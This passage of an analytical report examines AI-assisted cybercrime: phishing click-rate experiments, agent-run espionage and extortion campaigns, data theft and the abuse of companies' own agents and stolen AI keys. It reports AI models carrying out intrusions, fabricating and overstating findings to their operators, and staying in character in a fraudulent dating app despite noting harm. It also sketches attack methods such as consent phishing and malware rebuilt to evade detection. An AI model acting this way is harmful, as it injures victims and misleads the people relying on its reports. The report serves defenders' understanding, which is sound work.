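The participants were also unusually easy to reach. They had responded to university flyers and emails that offered a $5 gift card or donation, and had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". They also gave their affiliation and field of work, which the AI tool used to find the right person online. An email from a stranger about their research was roughly what they had signed up for, so they had less reason to be suspicious than an employee who receives the same email unprompted.

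The tie between AI and human experts is less impressive than it looks, because the experts wrote one message intended to suit many research interests, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, but 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The groups are too small to tell whether the experts would have done worse than the AI or still tied with it without the error.

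The experiment provides better evidence about how much labour AI saves. The AI tool found accurate and sufficient information on 88% of its targets and produced each email for about four cents. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person when they did the same work by hand for four people. Participants' comments suggest that the personal details mattered. About 40% of respondents in the two AI groups mentioned them as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

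Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports much lower rates from a much larger sample. Hoxhunt sells phishing training and sends simulated attacks to its customers' employees. Its AI agent sent 70,000 simulations. In March 2025, 2.78% of users clicked on the agent's simulations, compared with 2.25% for those by Hoxhunt's human specialists. In November 2024, the specialists had been slightly ahead, at 2.3% to the agent's 2.1%.

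The difference is about five extra clicks per 1,000 emails, though Hoxhunt describes it as AI overtaking elite human attackers. Part of the agent's task was to improve attacks that people had written, so some of its success is due to them. Hoxhunt also sells the agent as part of its training product and therefore has an interest in the result.

| Experiment | Recipients | Generic emails | AI emails | Human emails in the comparison |
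|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | University employees, warned a week earlier | 3.7% to 4.1% | 10.4% | 24.2%, written individually |
| Heiding and colleagues | Volunteers who expected marketing emails | 12% | 54% | 54%, one message for everyone |
| Hoxhunt | Users of a phishing training platform | Not measured | 2.78% | 2.25%, by the company's specialists |

The rates differ so much mainly because the recipients were different. Hoxhunt's users practise spotting simulated attacks, the university's employees had recently received a warning, and the volunteers had asked for emails. Other experiments confirm that the setting matters at least as much as who or what wrote the email. Czybik and colleagues describe a study of three organisations in which AI-written emails without personalisation had click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. That is three times the rate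 for Czybik and colleagues' own personalised emails.

A click rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, because the same kind of people received every version. But their results also varied, with the AI doing less than half as well as the human at the university, equally well with the volunteers and about 24% better on Hoxhunt's platform. The human messages were prepared differently each time, from a researcher with seven minutes per person to a single message for everybody. None of the experiments used a model from 2026, so current models may do better than any of these results suggest.

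### How 14 clicks became a general rate

The 54% figure has become far better known than the experiment that produced it. Microsoft (2025) lists an early version of the paper by Heiding and colleagues in the references of its annual *Digital Defense Report*. According to PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, that report gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts". Both percentages match the experiment, which is almost certainly their source.

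Without the number of participants, the comparison looks like a measurement of real attacks. One Microsoft summary presents the 54% alongside figures from the company's own monitoring, such as the share of 15.9 billion account creation attempts that came from bots. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) goes further, saying that "we are seeing" click rates reach 54% when attackers use AI, without naming a source. It also calls the change from 12% to 54% a 450% increase, but the higher rate is 4.5 times the lower one, which is a 350% increase.

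Microsoft may have other data that support a high rate, but it doesn't cite any. Heiding and colleagues observed 14 of 26 volunteers clicking on a link in 2024. Their control group is also a weak measure of "standard" phishing, since the 12% represents three people.

### Expected clicks in a firm of 1,000

The university's rates are a more sensible starting point for a company, but they are not a forecast. The table shows how many clicks a firm with 1,000 employees should expect if each employee receives one phishing email that gets past the filter. It also shows how many people an attacker would have to email for at least an even chance of one click. The table assumes that employees decide independently.

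| Kind of email | Expected clicks from 1,000 employees | Recipients needed for an even chance of one click |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 37 | 19 |
| Generic, written by a person | 41 | 17 |
| Personal, written by AI | 104 | 7 |
| Personal, written by hand | 242 | 3 |

The figure of 104 clicks assumes that the attacker can find public information about all 1,000 employees. If the firm resembled the university, the attacker could find it for about 518 of them, who would produce 54 clicks. The other 482 would receive a generic email and produce about 17, for a total of 71. If all 1,000 received a generic email, the total would be about 48. This is higher than the 37 or 41 in the table because most generic emails in the experiment went to people without public information, who clicked less. Personalisation would therefore add about 23 clicks, an increase of roughly half.

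At any of these rates, an attacker who emails the whole firm will almost certainly get a click. Personalisation matters more to an attacker who emails only a few people, for instance to avoid attention. Ten generic emails written by a person would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one click, compared with about two in three for ten personalised emails written by the AI.

The choice of experiment makes an even bigger difference. The same firm would expect 28 clicks at Hoxhunt's rate for AI emails and 538 at the volunteers' rate. A firm that already runs phishing exercises could use its own click rate as the baseline and estimate how much a personalised email might raise it.

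It is much less certain how many of the 104 clicks would lead to harm. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate in the research literature of how often a click earns the attacker money. For their economic analysis, they used rates from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. At those rates, 104 clicks would mean one to eight successful attacks, most likely two or three. But typing a password into a page that appears to be the company's own is quite different from buying something online, so the real share could be far higher. It also depends on the firm's sign-in methods, since stronger ones can make a stolen password useless.

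The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable relies on the same borrowed rates. In Heiding and colleagues' model, an attacker who spends about $16,000 worth of time building an AI phishing tool breaks even after targeting 2,832 people if 7.9% of clicks make money, but only after 45,860 if 0.6% do. The size of the profit is less trustworthy than the finding that fully automated phishing is more profitable than phishing by hand. That finding held in every version of the model, mainly because automation takes so little of the attacker's time.

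### Agents in a Russian espionage operation

Experiments measure whether an email works, but an attacker also has to choose victims, set up websites and servers, send the emails, notice when someone falls for one and use the access before losing it. Agents did most of this work for GTG-20006, the espionage group mentioned earlier. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group associated with the Russian state.

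Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or planned to attack. They included government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was particularly interested in military drones and their parts suppliers. It also targeted individuals, including people connected to US foreign policy and at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, whose WhatsApp conversations it tried to copy.

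In the phishing campaigns, agents gathered information about possible targets from public sources and compiled target lists. They registered the web domains, set up the servers behind them, sent the emails and watched for successful compromises. Once the group had access to an account, agents helped keep that access and copy the account's contents. Agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did.

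A human operator still chose each target and revised the agents' saved instructions when the results needed improvement, but left most of the other work to the agents.

The main phishing technique abused a genuine sign-in process for cloud email, so that victims authorised the attacker's access themselves. Through this campaign, the group gained access to mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. The group also broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to show guests fake pages that delivered malware to their phones and computers. It combined what it stole from guests' devices with the hotels' records to select further targets, especially people associated with Ukraine.

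The eight organisations out of 20 or so targets don't represent a 40% success rate, because some of the 20 appeared only in the group's plans and the group attacked others by different means. Anthropic doesn't report how many emails the agents sent or how many people ignored them. An organisation is a much easier target than an individual, because one careless employee can be enough. If the university's rate of 10.4% applied, emailing 20 people in a ministry would produce at least one click about 90% of the time.

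The case therefore shows that agents can successfully run the routine parts of a phishing campaign against serious targets. It can't show how much they improved the group's results. Anthropic points out that none of the attacks in its report relied on a technique new to defenders, and that the change was in how much human labour they required.

### Other phishing and fraud cases

AI played a smaller part in phishing by GTG-30006, an Iranian actor that targeted people inside Iran. The actor used Claude to build and test a phishing portal, fake sign-in windows and malware, but Anthropic did not see it use Claude to run live operations. Some of its web pages posed as tools for getting around internet censorship, and others belonged to an invented Persian-language news brand. The pages were designed to show malicious content only to visitors in Iran, which would have made them look harmless to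 most researchers abroad.

GTG-50020, the group that stole an AI vendor's keys, also ran phishing campaigns. It sent victims to imitations of identity verification sites, which passed everything on to the real service. The group captured the victims' documents and took over their verified sessions. Nothing would have seemed wrong to the victims, since they successfully completed a genuine identity check. Anthropic doesn't specify which parts of this scheme agents carried out.

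As well as using compromised credentials, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used phone calls, emails and imitation websites to trick employees into giving them access. Microsoft observed in 2025 that ransomware groups were moving from phishing emails towards phone calls and fake technical support. Experiments that count clicks on emails don't measure attacks made through calls or fake technical support.

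In another case, GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, used cheap access to Claude as bait. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. An employee who buys such access to save the company money could expose the company's credentials.

The largest operation Anthropic describes, measured by number of conversations, defrauded consumers. GTG-15001, an app studio based in China, ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users had a limited number of messages and matches and had to pay for more.

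This fraud still involved people. For roughly every three AI personas, the studio paid one real person to make video calls and follow users on social media. These workers did what the AI couldn't, which made the rest of the app more believable. Another AI model suggested replies for them to send. The system also tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic examined, including some in which users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

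The dating apps point to a gap in the experiments, which all tested a single email. A fraudster who can exchange dozens of messages with each victim has time to build trust, answer doubts and wait for a good moment. A person can do this with only a few victims at once, while an AI system can do it with thousands. It is unknown how much more often this succeeds than a single email, and a click rate would not measure it.

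### How typical these cases are

Most phishing probably involves much less AI than GTG-20006 used. Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that a person is typically still involved in running attacks that use AI. Attackers use AI to research targets, write more convincing messages and sort through stolen data. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly observed that attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting.

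Estimates of how many phishing emails AI writes are older and less certain. Hoxhunt put the share at between 0.7% and 4.7% of phishing emails that got past filters in 2024. The share has probably grown since then because AI-written emails cost so little to produce. But the text of a well-written email doesn't reliably show whether a person or AI wrote it, so any estimate based on the text will miss some AI-written emails.

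Phishing was a large industry before agents could run phishing campaigns. Tycoon2FA, a subscription service for phishers, produced tens of millions of emails a month and had links to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations from 2023 onwards. At its peak, it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. It stole session tokens as well as passwords, so its customers could get into accounts that required a second proof of identity. Microsoft and Europol seized 330 of its domains in 2026.

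Microsoft attributes Tycoon2FA's reach to a division of labour, in which different criminal services supplied the templates and servers, delivered the emails and sold the stolen access. Subscribers could already send phishing emails in bulk. Emails written for each recipient used to cost more, but at $0.03 each they are now affordable. Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026) still lists phishing and impersonation among the most exploited ways into an organisation. Attackers can now also aim phishing messages at the AI agents that read employees' email.

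## How have agents been used to steal data?

Criminals, spies and at least one political activist have used agents to steal data. In the best-documented cases, a person chose the victims and decided what to do with the data, while agents did much of the work in between. The agents explored the victims' systems, copied what they found and sorted it. Sorting matters because a thief who doesn't know what the stolen files contain can do little with them.

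### The extortion of 17 organisations

The extortionist GTG-2002 used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month in 2025, keeping working methods in a file of saved instructions. Anthropic lists government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions among the targets. The extortionist threatened to publish the victims' files rather than locking them as traditional ransomware does.

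Claude Code searched for vulnerable remote-access systems, collected credentials, moved through the victims' networks and helped decide which data to copy. The stolen data included social security numbers, bank details, patient information and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents.

Claude also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic also writes that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. For each victim, Claude drew up several ways to make money, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data to other criminals or threatening the individuals whose details it contained.

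Anthropic discovered the operation on its own service. It does not say how many victims paid, so the demands show only how much the extortionist hoped to earn.

### A suspected Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation by GTG-1002, a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

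Agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of which data to take. In one example, agents spent two to six hours getting into a database, copying it and analysing the contents. The operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results, or about 5% of the total time.

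Anthropic based its estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests to Claude, so the estimate may leave out work that the operators did elsewhere, such as planning or testing.

It also measures activity rather than useful results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as "critical discoveries". The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

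The agents were most autonomous once they reached the data. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted data, picked out proprietary information and categorised it by its value to an intelligence service. A person was involved only to approve what to take.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. But the group seems to have passed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted, so the bans may not have ended the spying.

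### Nine Mexican government bodies

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used AI models from two companies to attack Mexican federal and state agencies. The case is one of the most detailed on public record, because the Israeli company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's scripts, prompts and AI-written reports, but it is also one of the most disputed.

Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* summarises Gambit's findings. The attacker wrote 1,088 prompts. From these, the AI produced and ran 5,317 commands, about five per prompt, in 34 sessions. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands on government computers.

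The attacker's software sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis, and the model produced 2,597 reports on how the government's systems were set up. At half an hour per report, a person would have needed about 32 working weeks to write them all.

The attacker accessed 195 million records at the federal tax authority and 220 million civil records in Mexico City. In the state of Jalisco, the attacker accessed 37 database servers, which held health records and data on victims of domestic violence. The attacker also built a service that produced fake tax certificates.

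Published accounts of the case disagree on several points:

| Question | Earlier or alternative account | Account in Hackread |
|---|---|---|
| How many victims? | Ten agencies and a financial institution | Nine agencies |
| How many attackers? | A small group | One person |
| How much data? | 150 GB | Hundreds of millions of records |

The figures in the first and third rows of the middle column come from Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, which covers Gambit's initial findings. Gambit's later, fuller report is probably the better source for the number of agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* mentions a small group. It is hard to tell from logs of prompts and commands how many people were involved, since several people can share an account.

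The two largest sets of records total 415 million, more than three times Mexico's population of about 130 million, so they can't each represent a different living person. A tax register probably also includes companies and people who have died, and one person can appear in several civil records, such as those for a birth and a marriage. It is therefore plausible that hundreds of millions of records were stolen, but it would be wrong to count that many victims.

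It is also unclear how many of these records the attacker copied. If the 150 GB contained all 415 million, each record would average about 360 bytes, or a few lines of text. That is possible for simple database entries, but it would leave no room for anything else the attacker took. Either the attacker could view more records than they copied, or the early figure of 150 GB was incomplete.

SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute deny that they were breached. Gambit has an interest in publicising a dramatic case, and the agencies have an interest in denying it. The recovered material is strong evidence that someone used AI to run a large operation against these systems, but weaker evidence for the exact totals, particularly where they depend on an agent's reports of its own success.

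### The Bissa credential collection

In April 2026, investigators found an unsecured server belonging to an attacker who had collected credentials on a large scale. According to The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026), the attacker's own software had searched millions of internet-facing systems for a known weakness and exploited more than 900 of them. The investigators linked the software's alerts to a single operator. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports that the server had been active since at least September 2025.

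AI played a smaller part here than in the espionage campaign. Conventional software searched for and copied the data. The operator used Claude Code much as an honest developer would, to understand that software, fix its problems, plan improvements and document it.

The stolen files were mainly configuration files, where many companies store the passwords and keys their software needs. The archive contained over 30,000 distinct file names from 12 days in April. Its total of more than 65,000 entries overstates the theft because the software uploaded many files repeatedly. Keys for AI services were the largest category of credentials.

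The operator attacked almost anyone. The software summarised each new victim in a short alert, and the operator then tested the stolen access and went further into only the most valuable organisations, particularly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. One victim, a tax and financial advisory firm, lost bank-account data, tax documents and case files with social security numbers.

The server also held payroll, invoice and bank-account data from two other companies. The DFIR Report could not determine how the attacker got into either company, so these thefts may not have involved the scanning software.

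### A credential harvest in under six hours

Another credential theft in the second quarter of 2026 relied much more on agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the case in September. Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced it to a suspected financially motivated attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and launched further attacks from there.

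ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that an attacker took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions. Agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they arose, without a person stepping in.

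The attacks came from the first victim's systems, so they looked like traffic from a legitimate organisation, and from the outside that organisation appeared to be the attacker.

The six hours include building the system, which makes the case unusual. They probably don't include writing the prepared instructions or breaking into the first organisation, so someone starting from nothing would need longer. The published figure is the number of credentials collected, some of which may be out of date or give access to nothing of value.

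### ShinyHunters and the customers of a software provider

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for the suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. They used different tools and seemed to work separately, but followed the same general plan of stealing data and threatening to leak it.

One affiliate specialised in attacking companies that hold data for other companies. It breached a provider of online business software and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. It then copied over 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from more than 40 corporate tenants (the separate areas that a cloud service gives to each customer organisation) in about 34 hours, or about one set a minute. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

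The theft exposed all of these tenants, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the tokens the affiliate used, so the theft is not evidence of 40 further break-ins.

In another case, an attacker used Claude to work out how a software provider's systems fitted together and to build tools for copying data in bulk. The attacker took data belonging to thousands of the provider's customers. Even customers with excellent security of their own could have lost data, because the provider held it.

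Thieves also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to press the company to pay. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic doesn't say how many they copied.

The attackers also worked quickly. At one company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. At another, they used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic found these operations through activity on its service, then banned the accounts and contacted victims and authorities.

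### A hacktivist's searchable database

A hacktivist known as GTG-50029 attacked European political organisations in the spring of 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had got into at least 14. The hacktivist used a main agent to manage several others, which explored systems, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models.

The hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 GB of data. It included details of party members and donors, a mailbox with 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. About 140,000 records came from a platform for managing political campaigns and included people's political opinions.

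After the theft, the hacktivist used Claude to help build a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from earlier breaches, including national health identifiers. The software matched names, phone numbers and identity numbers across the sources. The hacktivist then put the search engine on anonymous websites, where anyone could look up people associated with the targeted political movement.

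Old breaches became more harmful as a result. A leaked phone number may cause little trouble on its own, but it can expose its owner to harassment when listed with their name and political affiliation. As with GTG-1002, Anthropic discovered the campaign by investigating misuse of Claude.

### Thefts reported since September

More recent reports describe similar operations, several targeting payment cards. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks. The operator compromised 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records.

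In November, the security company SOCRadar found a server that another attacker had left exposed. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reports that agents had broken into three payment processors and stolen 737,793 cards and more than four million other records. A payment processor handles cards for many shops, so the shops, like the software provider's customers, could lose data without anyone attacking them.

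Spain's data protection agency has reported the country's first breach of personal data by an AI agent, according to *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026). The agency's report is useful additional evidence because it comes from a regulator rather than an AI provider or a security company.

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes how, in December, the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for cloud credentials. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies.

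### How the thefts resemble each other

The seven main cases differ in purpose and in how much the agents did:

| Case | Main way in | Agents' part | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 organisations | Vulnerable remote-access systems | Much of the intrusion, copying and pricing | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Suspected Chinese espionage | Flaws that agents found | 80% to 90% of tactical work | Anthropic's monitoring |
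| Mexican government | Outdated software and old passwords | About 75% of remote commands, plus analysis | Gambit's recovery of the attacker's files |
| Bissa | A known software weakness | Improving the collection software | An exposed server |
| Six-hour harvest | A compromised cloud system | Building and running the campaign | Mandiant's investigation |
| GTG-50014 | Mostly stolen credentials | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Anthropic's monitoring |
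| GTG-50029 | Weaknesses in websites | Exploring systems and checking findings | Anthropic's monitoring |

Data thefts usually start with stolen credentials. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that compromised identities underpinned 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025. Stolen credentials were less often the first step in these seven cases, several of which began with vulnerable software. But credentials were important in all seven, because attackers needed them to get from one system to others or wanted to steal them.

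In the espionage campaign, agents entered through a software flaw, collected credentials and tested which systems each credential opened. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave agents credentials it had already stolen and let them move through victims' networks towards administrator access.

The next obstacle for a thief is that every company's systems are different. Suppose someone steals the password of an employee at the online shop. The customer records might be in a database named after a project that ended years ago, next to a dozen test copies with invented customers. A human intruder would need hours or days to work this out. An agent can read names, notes and documentation quickly, try something, and use the result to decide what to look at next, as it does when a new developer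 asks where the customer data is.

Anthropic observed that the ShinyHunters affiliates often gave agents a general goal, such as retrieving data from many targets, and let the agents work out the details. The affiliates may not have understood the systems they were stealing data from. Unusual or badly documented systems used to give companies some accidental protection, but agents have removed much of it.

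Agents also tend to copy data indiscriminately, because they can repeat the same operation for every customer or table with little extra effort. But the amount of data is a poor guide to its value. GTG-50020 took only about 26 GB from one company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, at least three times the highest figure in GTG-2002's ransom notes.

Agents also reduce the effort wasted on failed attempts. GTG-50029 got into a third of its targets, the card thief into about a quarter at most, and the espionage group had a handful of confirmed successes out of 30. The Bissa operator succeeded 900 times in millions of attempts. These rates aren't comparable, since one attacker chose particular organisations and another tried everything in reach. In each case, though, most attempts failed and the attacker still stole a great deal of data.

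People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had found and decided how to profit from it. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, so a theft that relies more on agents is not necessarily worse for the victim.

Whether any attack has been fully autonomous depends on the date and the definition. In September 2026, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Anthropic's report from the same month described agents that worked on several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. The two statements are compatible if "fully autonomous" excludes attacks whose targets a person has chosen.

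By November, Google had found a case that met its definition. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system succeeded on its own but left conspicuous traces. Those traces may not matter to a thief who expects to finish before anyone looks at them.

### Why sorting the data matters

Suppose the thief at the online shop copies 200,000 files. At 30 seconds per file, one person would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to skim them. Most of the files would be useless, such as old invoices, product photographs and several versions of the same presentation. A few might contain customers' bank details, or emails about a fault that the company has not admitted.

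An extortionist who hasn't read the files can only threaten to publish "everything", and the shop's managers may suspect a bluff or decide that nothing important has gone. They would find it much harder to dismiss a message that mentions the bank details and the unreported fault. The extortionist also needs to know what the shop can afford, because a demand that is far too high may end the negotiation, and one that is too low brings in less than the shop would have paid.

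AI models can read stolen files in a fraction of the time a person would need. GTG-2002's ransom notes included exact financial figures, employee numbers and threats based on the victim's industry regulations, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Writing such notes by hand for 17 organisations in a month would have been a lot of work for one person.

Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) describes Russian hackers who stole hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company and tried to extort $500,000, using AI to set the demand and negotiate.

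Agents can also sort data before it is stolen. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a suspected ransomware operator who broke into six organisations in June 2026. At one of them, the operator had Claude rank the victim's databases by importance, and it picked out the database behind the live business systems and the store of client documents. Claude then prepared copies of two databases, one of which the operator took. Copying only the most valuable data takes less time and moves less data, which makes the theft harder to notice.

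Sorting stolen credentials means finding out which ones still work and what they give access to. Help Net Security also describes an operation called Zerofot, whose operator used coding agents to build the collection software. In seven weeks it gathered 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 systems. A buyer would presumably pay more for such a list than for a much longer one full of expired passwords.

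A spy may gain more from understanding a product than from having a list of files. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days analysing it, learning how the product worked, which suppliers it depended on and what the manufacturer had not yet announced.

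AI valuations of stolen data may be inaccurate. The espionage campaign's agents mistook public information for important discoveries, and an extortionist's agent could just as easily overvalue an outdated customer list. No one has published data on whether victims pay more often, or pay larger sums, when AI has read their files. Criminals could also search stolen documents for words such as "passport" or "salary" long before they had language models.

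Mistakes can also alert the victim. At an Australian energy utility, another of the ransomware operator's targets, Claude edited a firewall's settings and the firewall became unreachable. On other victims' systems, it left descriptions of its own activity. Misjudging a file is less risky for an extortionist, because the victim can't see the error and usually doesn't know exactly what was in the stolen data either. The extortionist already has a summary, but the company may have to read its own 200,000 files to find out what it lost.

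## How can a company's own agents and staff access be turned against it?

An attacker who takes over a company's agent gains the access the company has given it and can skip much of the work of breaking in. An employee can misdirect the agent, a thief can steal the AI keys or sessions behind it, an outsider can steer it through something it reads or installs, or a staff member can approve a fake agent. Key theft is the best documented of these. In the most expensive case, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, using one of its internal AI tools.

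### Why agents are attractive targets

Suppose the online shop has an assistant that can read staff email, shared files, supplier contracts and the order database. Without it, a thief would have to find each system, get a credential for it and work out what it contained. The assistant already has the credentials and can search all four in response to one request.

The assistant's activity also looks normal. If an employee opened 300 documents in ten minutes, a security team might well ask why. An assistant that does the same is probably answering a question, so an alarm triggered by this behavior would go off too often to be useful.

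How much someone can get out of an agent depends on whose permissions it uses. Some agents use the permissions of the person asking, so a warehouse employee can get only what they could already open themselves. Others use one account for everyone. If that account can read the payroll, the warehouse employee may be able to get salaries from the agent without having access to the payroll system. The only safeguard would be an instruction to refuse, if the agent has one.

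The evidence for the four routes varies a great deal:

| Route | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An employee misdirects the agent | Indirect | Impostors used AI to get hired, which gave them an insider's access |
| A thief steals AI keys or sessions | Strong | Several real cases, all from one AI provider |
| Content or an add-on steers the agent | Moderate | An experiment, a count of malicious add-ons, a known flaw and some real thefts of keys |
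| Someone approves a fake agent | Weak for agents, strong for ordinary apps | A demonstration by researchers, and earlier campaigns that used fake apps |

### When an employee misdirects the agent

Many employees can open far more files than they need. Someone shares a folder with the whole firm because that is quicker than choosing names, and nobody removes the access afterwards. Suppose an employee at the shop can open 40,000 files but uses about 200. The rest might include a list of planned redundancies. The employee would find it only by chance, but an agent with the same permissions could find it in seconds.

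The employee has permission to open the file, so this involves no break-in. The agent's activity log might look the same if the head of personnel had asked the question.

An agent can also combine facts that reveal little separately. A few calendar entries, a travel booking and a lawyer's invoice could together show that the shop is about to buy a competitor. Restricting access to confidential files would not help much, because none of these files would need to be confidential.

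Anthropic's case studies include no employee who did this. Employers are better placed than Anthropic to notice, but a company that catches someone may prefer to dismiss them quietly.

### North Korean remote workers

There is better evidence of outsiders using AI to get hired. The North Korean workers that Anthropic described in August 2025 used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, tailor their CVs to job advertisements, prepare for interviews and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to do their work and reply to colleagues. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job.

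Most of that use was ordinary programming. Building the visible parts of websites and apps accounted for 61%, scripting and general programming for 26%, interview preparation for 10%, and server work for 3%. An employer who saw only the programming requests would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code, fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude. Its simulated examples of their questions include how to use Outlook and what a smiley meant. However, Anthropic could see only what the workers asked Claude, not what they could have done without it. Competent programmers also hand much of their work to AI, so "complete dependency" may be an exaggeration for some of these workers.

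North Korea used to train its remote workers for years, which limited how many it could deploy. If AI can supply the skills and fluent English that workers lack, the regime can use people with less training, and each can probably hold several jobs at once. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes.

A developer hired under a false name gets the same access as any other new developer, which may now include a coding agent connected to the company's software. The case is not an example of anyone misusing such an agent. Passing the interview and doing good work have become weaker evidence that new employees are who they claim to be.

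### What thieves gain from AI keys

People outside a company can misuse its AI access if they steal it. Anthropic lists three gains from a stolen key, which it calls loot, compute and cover.

Some criminal groups now steal only AI access, for its resale value. They often sell it through brokers to unauthorised resellers, who use up one stolen key and move on to the next.

Compute is the use of the model itself. Running many agents for days can be expensive, and attackers with a stolen key can charge that use to the key's owner. Affiliates of ShinyHunters (GTG-50014) used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

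Requests made with a stolen key appear under its owner's name, and a careful thief's are hardest to spot when the owner is a company that makes many requests itself. Suppose a shop's customer support agent makes about 20,000 requests a day, give or take 2,000. A thief who adds 500 increases the total by 2.5%, which nobody would notice from the total alone. The hacktivist GTG-50029 deliberately mixed requests with those of the stolen keys' owners.

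These gains don't depend on the victim having valuable data, so a small firm that a data thief would ignore can still have a key worth stealing.

A stolen key usually gives access to the model but not to the company's files, which are stored elsewhere. A stolen session token can be worse, because a thief who copies one from an employee signed in to the shop's assistant may be able to read that employee's past conversations and use every system connected to the assistant. The attackers in Anthropic's cases mainly used stolen AI access to run their own operations, but the same theft could also expose the victim's data.

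An attacker can keep access even after the victim replaces a stolen key. Anthropic found fake AI services whose software stayed on the victim's device. When the victim reset a compromised account, the software sent the attacker the new session.

### GTG-50020 and the AI vendors

GTG-50020 used stolen keys in most of these ways. It turned to the AI industry after attacking hotel booking and financial technology companies. As described earlier, it hijacked an AI vendor's automated test environment and obtained the credentials stored there.

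According to Anthropic, the actor first took the vendor's live AI keys. The actor's attack system then automatically switched from its own keys to the stolen ones, so the vendor was paying for the attack as it continued.

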